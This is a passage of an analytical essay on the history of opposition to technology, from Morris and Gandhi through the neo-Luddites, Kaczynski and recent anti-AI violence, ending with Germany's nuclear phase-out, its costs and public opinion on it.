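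*The Arts and Crafts* (1897), by a writer for *The Studio* magazine who sympathised with the movement, argued that showpieces suited a museum or a millionaire but did nothing for the average home. It called for artists to collaborate with less well-equipped craftsmen on simple electroplate and everyday pottery.

Morris blamed the profit system for the high prices of handmade goods, but a hand loom takes more hours than a power loom to produce a yard of cloth, whoever owns it. He argued that society wasted most of its labour on making useless goods and supporting idle people, so a socialist England would have time to spare for handwork. If he overestimated the waste, handmade goods would have been scarce under socialism too.

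### Gandhi and Manchester cloth

In India, opposition to machine-made goods was also opposition to foreign rule. M. K. Gandhi wrote *Hind Swaraj* in Gujarati in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa, and published his own translation, *Indian Home Rule*, the following March. Four days later the governments of India, Bombay, Madras and Bengal banned the book. *Hind Swaraj and Other Writings* quotes an official report warning that passive resistance might spread to railway, postal and telegraph workers.

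Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj* is a dialogue between a sceptical reader and an editor, who gives Gandhi's views. In the chapter *Machinery*, the editor calls machinery the chief symbol of modern civilisation and says that it "represents a great sin". He argues that Manchester had nearly destroyed Indian handicraft, but only because Indians wore its cloth. Rothermund, in *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, describes the same reasoning in the book's theory that the British kept India because Indians cooperated with them. By this reasoning, boycotting mill cloth was practice for refusing to cooperate with British rule.

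In *Hind Swaraj*, a dialogue between a reader and an editor who speaks for Gandhi, Gandhi opposed replacing British mills with Indian ones. He thought an Indian Rockefeller would be no better than the American one, and preferred to keep sending money to Manchester for cloth. When the reader points out that a machine will print these opinions, the editor replies that people sometimes use poison to kill poison.

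Gandhi later qualified the charge, as extracts in *Gandhi on machinery* show. In 1919 he said India had room for mills as well as handlooms. In 1924 he objected to "the craze for machinery, not machinery as such", and made an exception for the Singer sewing machine, which he believed its inventor had built out of love for his wife. When a questioner pointed out that making sewing machines would require a factory with power-driven machinery, Gandhi replied, according to *Hind Swaraj or Indian Home Rule*, that he was "socialist enough" to want the state to own such factories.

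Gandhi usually judged a machine by whether it displaced people who had no other work. In 1922 he wrote that Indian peasants were idle for at least four months of the year and that the spinning wheel would give them an income. His argument applied to a country with surplus labour, and in 1931 he said that Western observers were wrong to judge India by Western conditions. But he never became an enthusiast for machinery, and in 1945 he warned that a country with more machinery would need an army to protect it.

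Gandhi had learned much from Ruskin, whose *Unto This Last* he read in 1904 and later paraphrased in Gujarati. Indian socialists were harder to persuade. Jawaharlal Nehru, the future prime minister, told Gandhi in 1945 that *Hind Swaraj* had seemed completely unreal even when he first read it. Nehru's governments later built dams and steelworks.

### Germany: soil, race and steel

Germany industrialised later and much faster than England. From the late nineteenth century, Germans who disliked the effects formed life-reform groups, which promoted vegetarian food, natural medicine, nudism and rural settlements. The Wandervogel, a youth movement that began in a Berlin suburb around 1900, took schoolchildren out of the city to hike and sing folk songs. Neither movement was politically uniform. Life reformers included socialists, anarchists and racial nationalists. Some Wandervogel branches refused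 Jewish members, while young Zionists formed their own hiking league, Blau-Weiss, on the Wandervogel model.

The völkisch movement was nationalist by definition. Its followers believed that the *Volk*, a people united by blood, had its roots in a particular soil and landscape. Reviewing the historian George Mosse, The New York Review of Books described a tradition that put feeling above intellect and placed the golden age in a medieval past, before industry had uprooted the people. Dickinson College's *The Volk and Other Ideological Influences on National Socialism* draws on Mosse to describe how völkisch writers treated anyone without roots as less than fully alive. They applied this above all to Jews, whom they associated with cities and finance, so hostility to industry could turn into hostility to Jews.

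Mosse's *The Crisis of German Ideology* (1964) traced the spread of these ideas through schools, youth groups and respectable conservatism into the Weimar Republic, where the Nazis took them up. In *The Politics of Cultural Despair* (1961), Fritz Stern studied three writers, Paul de Lagarde, Julius Langbehn and Arthur Moeller van den Bruck, who blamed liberalism and commerce for spiritual emptiness and longed for national rebirth. The Nazis took the name "Third Reich" from a book Moeller published in 1923. Stern argued that despair over modern culture had taught educated Germans to despise liberal politics and to mistake a violent alternative for idealism, though he did not think it had produced Nazism by itself.

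Mosse later denied that völkisch thought had to end in Nazism. He cited Gustav Landauer, a Jewish anarchist who imagined the *Volk* as a democratic community of equals. Right-wing soldiers murdered Landauer in 1919.

The Nazis built motorways and rockets, which is hard to explain if they were rebelling against industry. Jeffrey Herf (1984), in *Reactionary modernism*, argued that an important part of the German right had accepted modern technology before Hitler took power. German conservatives had long contrasted *Kultur*, the inner life of the nation, with *Zivilisation*, the shallow and commercial West, and had treated technology as part of *Zivilisation*. Around 1900, professors at technical universities began to argue that it belonged to *Kultur*, and in the 1920s Ernst Jünger, Oswald Spengler, Carl Schmitt and others brought that argument to a wider public. These writers still rejected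 Enlightenment reason, and they blamed materialism on the market instead of the machine. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, called this combination of ideas a "steellike romanticism". The writers also had a practical motive for accepting technology, since a state that refused it would be weak in war.

Herf's evidence comes from intellectuals, engineers and propagandists, so it cannot explain why millions of Germans voted for Hitler. Much of what Mosse and Stern argued also still holds, because the thinkers Herf describes kept the romantic nationalism that the earlier books had found. But his evidence undermines the idea that hostility to machines made that nationalism dangerous, since a German could admire technology and still want a racial state.

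Herf treats the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, as a more ambivalent member of the group. In "The Question Concerning Technology", a 1953 lecture, Heidegger argued that modern technology is more fundamentally a way of seeing the world than a collection of machines. It makes everything appear as a resource available for use. The Rhine becomes a source of water pressure for a power station, and people become human resources. Heidegger called this *Gestell*, or enframing, and thought people could not free themselves from it by either welcoming or condemning machines. His former student Herbert Marcuse developed a related criticism for the New Left of the 1960s, whose politics were very different.

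### The same complaint in opposed politics

In *Romanticism Against the Tide of Modernity* (1992, English translation 2001), Michael Löwy and Robert Sayre define Romanticism as a criticism of modern capitalist civilisation in the name of values from a precapitalist past. Romantics complain that capitalism reduces everything to quantities, makes life mechanical and dissolves the ties between people. They disagree about what to do. Restitutionists want to restore the old order, and conservatives want to preserve what is left of it. Fascists combine the complaint with hatred of democracy and, often, of Jews. Resigned Romantics think the loss is permanent, while reformists hope to recover the old values within the present system. Revolutionary or utopian Romantics look for those values in a new kind of society.

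Morris clearly belongs with the revolutionaries, and the older Carlyle is closer to the restitutionists. The engineers Herf describes don't fit the scheme well, because they attacked the market but accepted modern machinery.

Jackson Lears found that the same feelings could also help people accept modern life. *No Place of Grace* (1981) studies educated Americans between 1880 and 1920 who felt that comfort and routine had made their lives unreal. They turned to handicraft, medieval art, Catholic ritual, Asian religion and dreams of military valour. Lears took their protest seriously but argued that it mostly helped them adapt to the new corporate economy. American craft leaders began with Ruskin's concern for the worker but gradually came to offer woodwork as a restorative hobby for tired professionals. The taste for military valour helped make overseas empire attractive.

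Some of today's objections to AI resemble these older ones. Illustrators complain about cheap, inferior images much as Hammond complained about shoddy goods, and Mueller's praise for the Luddites' pride in their work could have come from Morris. Lee's call for socialists to refuse AI is similar to Ruskin's appeal to buyers and Gandhi's boycott of cloth. It faces the same difficulty as the Arts and Crafts workshops, because people with money and time can refuse a cheap product more easily than others can. But much of the opposition isn't Romantic in Löwy and Sayre's sense. Translators can object to falling fees, and critics can say that chatbots make mistakes, without admiring any earlier civilisation.

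Herf compared his subjects with later critics of computers. In his preface, he complained that intellectuals still distrusted reason and credited technology with qualities it did not have, while knowing little about how it worked. Kagan-Kans makes a similar charge against the left's AI critics. The charge also applies to enthusiasts for technology, such as the German writers in Herf's history who endowed machines with a national soul.

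The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner, openly identifies with part of the antimodern tradition. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he opposes AI to defend people, place, prayer and the past, and calls his position reactionary radicalism. A socialist could agree with much of what he says about screens and still reject his programme.

A critic of industry can be placed politically by who they think should control the machines and who belongs to the community they want to protect. For Morris that community was a society of equals, while for the völkisch movement it was a race. Anyone who calls the left's AI critics heirs of the völkisch movement would need to show that they also define the community by race, because disliking machines is no evidence of that. Admiring technology is equally weak evidence of fascism, even though Jünger and Goebbels admired it and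 some critics argue that AI itself serves the far right.

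## The New Left and the neo-Luddites, 1964 to 1995

By the 1960s, American critics of industrial life were writing more about computers and large organisations than about looms. The New Left, a loose movement of students, civil-rights workers and opponents of the Vietnam War, distrusted corporations, Soviet communism and the liberal officials who ran American universities. Its members objected to institutions that treated people as items to be sorted, and few of them expected a machine to take their jobs.

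### Berkeley and the punch card

In late 1964 the University of California at Berkeley forbade students to raise money for political causes on campus, and the Free Speech Movement formed in protest. One of its leaders, Mario Savio, had worked for civil rights in Mississippi that summer. In *An End to History*, Savio (1964) called the dispute at Berkeley another phase of the same struggle.

On 2 December Savio addressed students who were about to occupy Sproul Hall, the administration building. A liberal had defended the university's president, Clark Kerr, by asking whether the manager of a firm would publicly oppose his board of directors. In the archive's transcript, *Mario Savio's speech before the FSM sit-in*, Savio accepts the comparison. If the university is a firm, he says, then the faculty are employees and the students are "raw material", and the students refuse to become a product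 for any client, whether government, industry or organised labour. He says that when "the operation of the machine" becomes odious enough, people have to put their bodies on the gears and make it stop. *Free Speech Movement Historic Moment* reports that police arrested 773 people the next day and more than 10,000 students went on strike.

In *Do not fold, spindle or mutilate*, Lubar (1991) argues that Savio's machine stood for information technology at least as much as for society in general. The transcript doesn't mention a computer, so Lubar relies on what Savio and other students said elsewhere. Savio wrote, for example, that the university processed individuals until they emerged as IBM cards with degrees.

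Berkeley registered students for classes with punch cards, stiff cards on which patterns of holes recorded data. Companies printed warnings on such cards not to fold, mutilate or "spindle" them (impale them on a desk spike). One student wore a sign asking people not to bend, fold, spindle or mutilate him. Others got hold of blank cards, punched "FSM" and "STRIKE" into them and wore them as name tags. Some burned their registration cards, as opponents of the Vietnam War burned draft cards.

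Lubar thinks the pranks show how much the students had in common with the administrators, since both groups liked to control the machinery. Calvin Trillin reported in *The New Yorker* in March 1965 that the movement's leaders, with some embarrassment, had borrowed the university's IBM machine to keep track of their legal cases.

### Four theories of a technological society

Several older writers developed theories to explain this discontent. They agreed that modern technology had become a system that shaped people's wants and politics, but disagreed about whether anyone could redirect it.

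The bleakest account came from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. By "technique" he meant any method that people work out rationally and adopt because it is efficient, including advertising, police files and teaching methods as well as machinery. Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous, an idea Winner (1977) examined in *Autonomous Technology*. Once a more efficient method exists, a firm or an army that refuses it will lose to one that accepts it, so firms and armies have little choice. Each method also causes problems that seem to need further methods, as when cars cause congestion that traffic engineers must then manage. He thought public ownership would change little, since Soviet managers pursued efficiency too. Ellul denied being a fatalist, but the ways out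 he allowed were a general war, an act of God, or enough people becoming aware of the danger and asserting their freedom.

Ellul's mechanism is convincing for an arms race, but less so where people disagree about what counts as efficient. In Noble's history of machine tools, managers preferred a method that gave them control over machinists, even if it meant somewhat lower output. Governments also occasionally reject technologies. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, partly because of its cost and noise.

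Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, thought that comfort did much to keep people under control. Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, described the advanced industrial countries as living in a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". Factories supply workers with cars and televisions, advertising teaches them to want more, and people come to identify with the society that provides these things. *One-Dimensional Man* argues that thought and behaviour then become one-dimensional, because people can no longer take seriously any aim that goes beyond the existing order. This gave the New Left an explanation of why American workers weren't revolutionary. Calhoun, in *Foreword*, agrees that Marcuse was a key influence on the movement but complains that readers often see him as nothing more.

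Marcuse was nevertheless more hopeful about machines than Ellul. He knew Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and expected full automation of necessary work to free people's time. But he thought domination had shaped science and engineering themselves, so a free society would need to build different goals into its machines from the start. Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher from the same Frankfurt tradition, objected in 1968 that nobody could say what this different science would be. He thought that under any social system people have to control nature to live, and that the real danger was experts settling questions that citizens ought to argue about.

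In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American historian Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Neolithic. Authoritarian technics is centred on a system and is immensely powerful but unstable, while democratic technics is weaker but more durable. P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics* quotes his definition of the democratic kind as a "small scale method of production" that remains under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when they use machines. Mumford thought people accept authoritarian technics because it offers them abundance as a bribe. He did not think that all technology had to change, and he believed that "large areas of technology" could still be "redeemed by the democratic process".

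Mumford later called the authoritarian system a "megamachine" and compared the builders of rockets with the builders of the pyramids. The comparison is loose, because rocket programmes, unlike the pyramids, paid for new techniques that spread through the rest of industry. It's also hard to see how small workshops could produce vaccines or run a railway. But his distinction does suggest a practical test, which is whether the people who use a machine can direct it.

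In *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), Theodore Roszak, who popularised the term "counterculture", defined technocracy as a society whose rulers justify themselves by citing technical experts, who in turn justify themselves by citing science. Such a society recognises no authority above science, so a citizen who disagrees appears merely ignorant. Roszak faulted Marxists, Marcuse included, for sharing too much of this faith in secular reason. He hoped that young people would recover poetry, ritual and visionary experience. That would give them reasons to refuse an expert's goals, but it would not help them judge whether a particular reactor or drug is safe. His later book *The Cult of Information* (1986) criticised computers and artificial intelligence, and its 1994 edition was subtitled "A Neo-Luddite Treatise".

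### Sabotage in Toulouse, a plan at Lucas Aerospace

These theories did not make clear what someone who worked with the machines should do about them. A French group and a British group gave very different answers.

In April 1980, saboteurs entered the offices of Philips Data Systems in Toulouse and burned programs and records. They struck the computer maker CII-Honeywell-Bull a few days later. The group called itself CLODO, which stood for Committee for the Liquidation or Subversion of Computers and is also French slang for a tramp. Its members said they worked in data processing and called the computer "the favorite tool of the dominant", used to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. The attacks continued at intervals until 1983, when CLODO hit the local offices of the American firm Sperry-Univac. The group killed nobody, and the police never identified its members.

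CLODO's name referred to both liquidating computers and turning them to other uses, but its fires could only destroy them. The campaign had no visible effect on French computing. By 1982 the state telephone service had begun giving households free Minitel terminals, which connected them to an early online network. Unlike the stockingers of 1811, who could hurt a particular hosier and then offer him terms, CLODO made no offer that Philips could have accepted.

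Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with about 18,000 employees, drew up their own plan after Tony Benn, the Labour industry secretary, met them in 1974 and encouraged them to do so. Roughly half the company's work was military, and its staff expected heavy job losses. The stewards wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas but received only a handful of useful replies, so they sent their members a questionnaire asking what skills and equipment each site had and what it could make that people needed.

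The resulting Lucas Plan of January 1976 proposed some 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid engines and a vehicle that could run on roads and rails. The stewards also wanted to change how people worked. Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's leaders, feared that computer-aided design would do to draughtsmen what Taylor's methods had done to machinists. He favoured systems that left judgement with a skilled person and used the computer to support it.

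Management refused to negotiate over the plan, the government didn't force it to, and the company dismissed Cooley in 1981. Supporters point out that several of the products later became large industries. This shows that the stewards judged demand well, but it doesn't prove that Lucas could have made money from the products in 1976, and some would have needed public buyers. Still, the workers wanted to keep their machines and objected only to what they were used for and who decided it, which is strong evidence against the view that left-wing opponents of a technology simply want less of it.

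### The neo-Luddites

Chellis Glendinning, an American psychologist, wrote the later movement's programme, "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", published in the *Utne Reader* in 1990. She had interviewed people whose health had suffered from asbestos, radiation, contraceptive devices and other products. She began the manifesto by stating that neo-Luddites were not against technology, which she called intrinsic to human creativity. She argued that all technologies are political, and that people judge them too narrowly when they ask only what a device does for them personally.

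Glendinning then called for the dismantling of nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with television. She wanted to replace them with decentralised technologies, such as solar and wind power, that their users would help to create. The programme owes a good deal to Mumford and is consistent with his distinction, but a reader in 1990 could reasonably have called it opposition to most modern technology. The manifesto did not explain who would dismantle these technologies, or what would happen to people who depended on, say, chemical fertiliser for food.

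The best-known neo-Luddite was Kirkpatrick Sale, whose career connects the two movements. He had written a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left student organisation, and in 1995 published *Rebels Against the Future*, which presented the Luddites as a model. To promote his ideas, he smashed a computer on stage with a sledgehammer. He said "It felt wonderful", according to Elon University's archive of predictions about the internet.

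Sale objected to computers on moral grounds because he thought they helped the large forces of civilisation make money and produce things more efficiently, and so sped up the destruction of nature. Unlike the Luddite croppers, who objected that machines would ruin their trade, he opposed industrial civilisation as a whole and believed it would soon collapse.

### The bet on collapse by 2020

Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, interviewed Sale in 1995 and asked whether he would bet on his forecast. According to Elon University, Sale gave three measures: the economy would collapse, the poor would rebel within countries while poor countries turned on rich ones, and environmental damage would make places such as Australia unlivable. Kelly took out a cheque for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", which he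 summarised as the failure of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and environmental disasters "of some significant size". Sale wrote a cheque too, and Elon University reports that both men said they hoped Kelly was right.

Their shared book editor, William Patrick, held the cheques and agreed to decide the matter. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, reprints his ruling of 31 December 2020. Patrick scored each disaster separately:

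| Disaster | Patrick's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental disaster | Fires, floods, melting ice and record heat put the world at least close to it | Sale |
| Economic collapse | Leading currencies were sound and the Dow had recently reached 30,000, even in a pandemic | Kelly |
| War between rich and poor | There was serious unrest, but also a growing middle class in China and India | A toss-up, with an edge to Sale |

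Scored this way, the contest leaned towards Sale. Patrick nevertheless gave the bet to Kelly, in what he called "a squeaker", because the word "convergence" meant that all three disasters had to happen together.

The result was close in large part because of how Kelly worded the bet. He promised that the world would be "not even close" to collapse, so Sale could win without one, and "some significant size" was a far lower bar than an uninhabitable continent. Sale had been much more exact, predicting that the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, that an ozone hole would empty Australia, and that new diseases would make Africa unlivable from the Sahara southwards. None of this had happened by 2020, so Sale clearly lost by the standard of his own predictions.

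Sale did not accept the ruling. In Steven Levy's *Wired* report, quoted in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek, 2021), Sale says the world is much closer to his prediction, and Kelly calls him a cad. Sale also ignored or declined an offer to bet double or nothing on 2045.

The result is strong evidence against predicting a date for the end of industrial civilisation, but weaker evidence for Kelly's explanation that Sale had underestimated people's capacity to solve problems with new tools. The ozone layer doesn't fit either man's view neatly. Industry developed substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying it, but governments had agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, so a legal restriction on a technology helped to prevent one of the disasters that Sale expected.

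### Kaczynski and "leftism"

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had taught at Berkeley in the late 1960s, carried out a bombing campaign against people he associated with modern technology. Between 1978 and his arrest in 1996, he killed three people and injured 23. *The Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995, after he promised to stop killing if it appeared.

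Kaczynski argued in his manifesto that people need to pursue goals that demand real effort, and that industrial society leaves them only artificial ones. He thought nobody could keep the good technologies and discard the bad, because the parts of the system depend on one another, and he wanted a revolution to destroy all of this technology. Sean Fleming, a political theorist who studied Kaczynski's papers, traced these ideas to the zoologist Desmond Morris, the psychologist Martin Seligman and Ellul, a Christian who rejected violence.

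Kaczynski's manifesto opens with a long attack on "leftism", which he identified with socialists, feminists, campaigners for minorities and animal rights, and others. He attributed their politics to feelings of inferiority and excessive obedience to social rules. Near the end he warned opponents of technology to keep leftists out of their movement, because leftists were collectivists and would want the machines for themselves once they had power. That claim has some basis in the case of Lenin and others who wanted to take over the factories.

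Some neo-Luddites found parts of the manifesto persuasive. Sale wrote in *The Nation* that its author's principal beliefs were reasonable, though he was judging the text and not the killings. The manifesto therefore overlaps with the left in its diagnosis, which Ellul had supplied to readers of many kinds, but not in its programme or its account of who was to blame.

### Anti-technology violence in 2026

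Kaczynski now has admirers across several extremist movements. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, is the main scholar of what he calls anti-technology extremism. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he describes its central belief as being that technology is a "mega-machine" in which humans are mere cogs, a view much like Mumford's. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes people who aim only to destroy technology from extremists who add anti-technology ideas to another cause.

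Six attacks between November 2025 and April 2026, listed in Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026), brought the subject to public attention. Anarchists claimed four: an arson attack on a data-centre site at Meudon in France, the burning of power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes, and attacks on a research centre in Pisa and on electrical facilities around Bourges. The other two targeted people's homes, and the suspected motives were not tied to any organised movement. *Beyond Misuse* reports that on 6 April someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Investigators found writings in which he warned that advanced AI would probably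 lead to human extinction.

*After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported gunfire at the house within three days of the firebombing, though the authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI. The man accused of the firebombing was still awaiting a preliminary hearing in July, when new details emerged about his mental health, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

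Lubrano accepts that anarchists have been heavily involved and that people have historically associated this violence with the far left. But eco-fascists, who combine racial nationalism with a cult of nature, have attacked 5G masts in several countries. A network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which fits neither left nor right well, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. Lubrano concludes that nobody should treat the phenomenon "solely as a left-wing issue". Each group's share of the attacks is not yet known, because no comprehensive database exists and officials have filed many cases under other headings, often classing even Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

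Whatever the shares are, they would describe very few people. Lubrano told Fortune (2026) that it was easy to conflate violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause, and he notes elsewhere that much of the opposition to data centres has been non-violent and concerned with their costs. GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association can't show that the fear causes the support, and telling a pollster that violence is justified is very different from committing it.

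*Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, suggests why AI in particular might provoke attacks on individuals. When an algorithm denies someone a benefit or removes a job, there may be no identifiable person who made the decision. The article calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that people then direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local councillor. By contrast, a stockinger in 1811 knew which hosier owned the frame. The article doesn't test this theory, and the Altman case fits it poorly, since the suspect reportedly feared a future catastrophe rather than reacting to an injury he had already suffered. The article's other condition for violence is that people see no legitimate way to obtain redress. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a related worry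 that describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

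## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Kirkpatrick Sale did not slow the spread of computers by smashing one with a sledgehammer. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops had far more effect. Germany has closed all its reactors, and most European farmers still grow no GM crops. Critics who warn the left against opposing AI often cite these two campaigns because they think the campaigners got much of what they wanted and caused harm as a result.

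### From the bomb to the power station

People protested against nuclear weapons well before they protested against power stations. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a mass movement against the bomb formed in Japan. British marchers walked from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in 1958. Much of the left still had high hopes for civilian reactors. In their 1959 programme, the German Social Democrats looked forward to an atomic age that could free people from worry if humanity used its power over nature only for peaceful purposes.

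German opposition to reactors began to grow quickly in a conservative farming district. In the early 1970s the state of Baden-Württemberg proposed a nuclear plant at Wyhl, a village near the French border, where winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would cloud their vineyards. They occupied the building site in February 1975, and students from Freiburg joined them. Police cleared the site, but a crowd of more than 20,000 took it back within days. A court halted the work that spring, and the utility never built the plant.

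American campaigners copied the tactic. The Clamshell Alliance, founded in 1976, tried to stop a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In May 1977 police arrested 1,414 of its supporters at the site and held some of them in armouries for up to 12 days. One of Seabrook's two planned reactors still opened in 1990, but by then the plant's main owner had cancelled the other and gone bankrupt. In 1976 California barred new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste.

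In West Germany, opponents of nuclear reactors and opponents of nuclear missiles together founded the Green party in 1980. Its founders included conservatives such as Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democrat MP, who soon left. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe and won votes for anti-nuclear parties. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared Swedish municipalities and found that voters in heavily contaminated areas were more likely to support the Greens, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power.

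The German Greens entered national government with the Social Democrats in 1998 and negotiated a gradual end to nuclear power. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and an estimated 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power. Merkel shut eight of the seventeen reactors almost at once and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

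A conservative chancellor therefore made the decision that critics usually blame on the Greens. But the anti-nuclear movement had spent more than thirty years making a phase-out popular, and Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports that the only politicians who opposed the 2011 measure wanted to close the plants even faster. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, also describes an alliance of miners, trade unions and Social Democrats that campaigned against nuclear power to protect the coal industry and its jobs.

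### What replaced the German reactors

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), which studied the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. Coal became cheaper and wind and solar power grew quickly over the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

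They instead trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records. The model used demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants to predict how much electricity each power plant produced. They ran it once with the closures and once as if the ten reactors had stayed open.

On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Plants burning hard coal produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power generation by 13 per cent. The economists combined each plant's extra pollution with published estimates of pollution's effect on health, and attributed more than 1,100 additional deaths a year to the phase-out.

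They put the total cost at about $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value they placed on those deaths. The benefit of lower accident risk and less waste was only $0.2 billion, or $2 billion when they multiplied the standard estimate of those risks by ten. They estimated that the policy would break even only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident within 21 years.

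The exact figure is less certain than the finding that the costs exceeded the benefits. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants to estimate deaths, the cost of mortality fell by half, to $4.3 billion. They also assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80 per cent of capacity. This seems high for two of the eight closed in 2011, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, which had been idle since 2007 and 2009. In the version published in 2022, they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year and still found that the costs exceeded the benefits.

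In the WePlanet report, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimated a much higher total of 24,000 deaths up to March 2026. Most of the difference comes from counting more reactors over more years, since both estimates imply slightly over 20 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power. But the higher estimate assumes that the reactors would have matched their 2010 output every year and that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost output until 2023, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that gas and imports made up about a third of the loss.

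Grist accepts that renewables more than made up for the electricity lost in the phase-out, as its defenders often point out, but explains that the same wind turbines and solar panels would have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse for society than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops burning fossil fuels.

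### Costs, waste and accidents

Outside Germany, it's often hard to show that protesters stopped a plant. American utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, when construction costs and interest rates were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. After 2010, cheap shale gas made some existing reactors unprofitable, so owners closed plants in Wisconsin and Vermont. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original budget, although no mass movement obstructed their construction.

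But protest can raise costs, so the two explanations overlap. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence that local opposition mattered. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) gives more weight to fossil-fuel interests. After Chernobyl, construction delays increased in democracies, and nuclear growth slowed most in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. The delays also kept older, less safe reactors in use for longer.

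The dangers were also real. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), the Chernobyl accident contaminated 3,110 square kilometres so badly that people had to leave. One Japanese research centre put the cost of Fukushima at between 35 and 80 trillion yen, most of which the public will pay rather than the plant's owner. Germany has not yet chosen a permanent site for its high-level waste. A voter who would accept many small, certain harms to avoid a slight chance of catastrophe is not necessarily confused, though Jarvis and colleagues calculate that only extreme risk aversion would justify the German decision.

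### Where the left stands on nuclear power now

Nuclear power still divides Germans along party lines. SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), a survey of 1,944 adults conducted with YouGov in March, asked whether Germany had been right to phase out nuclear power. The table groups respondents by their 2025 vote.

| Voters | Exit was right (%) | Exit was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 80 | 13 |
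| Die Linke | 69 | 25 |
| Social Democrats | 62 | 32 |
| Christian Democrats | 32 | 63 |
| AfD (far right) | 9 | 90 |
| All respondents | 40 | 53 |

In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of German residents had supported the phase-out. The questions differed, but with a shift this large, some people must have changed their minds. The shift followed a severe energy crisis. Left-wing voters have moved less than others. Germans now worry more about waste than about accidents. In SINUS-Institut's survey, 54 per cent said the lack of a permanent store for nuclear waste frightened them, while 22 per cent were seriously worried about an accident in Europe.

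In May 2026, Christian Democrats voted in committee with the three parties to their left to reject an AfD motion on nuclear power (Bundestag 2026). The vote is weak evidence of the Christian Democrats' opinion of reactors, since mainstream German parties routinely vote down AfD motions.

American Democrats are more favourable towards nuclear power. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 42 per cent of Democrats and those leaning towards the party wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, up ten points from 2021. Among Republicans the figure was 52 per cent, and the gap between the parties was narrower than for any other energy source in the poll. Even so, 59 per cent of Democrats would oppose a plant in their own area. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reports that Kathy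 Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, wants new plants, and suggests that rising electricity prices, caused partly by data centres' demand, may be increasing support for nuclear power.

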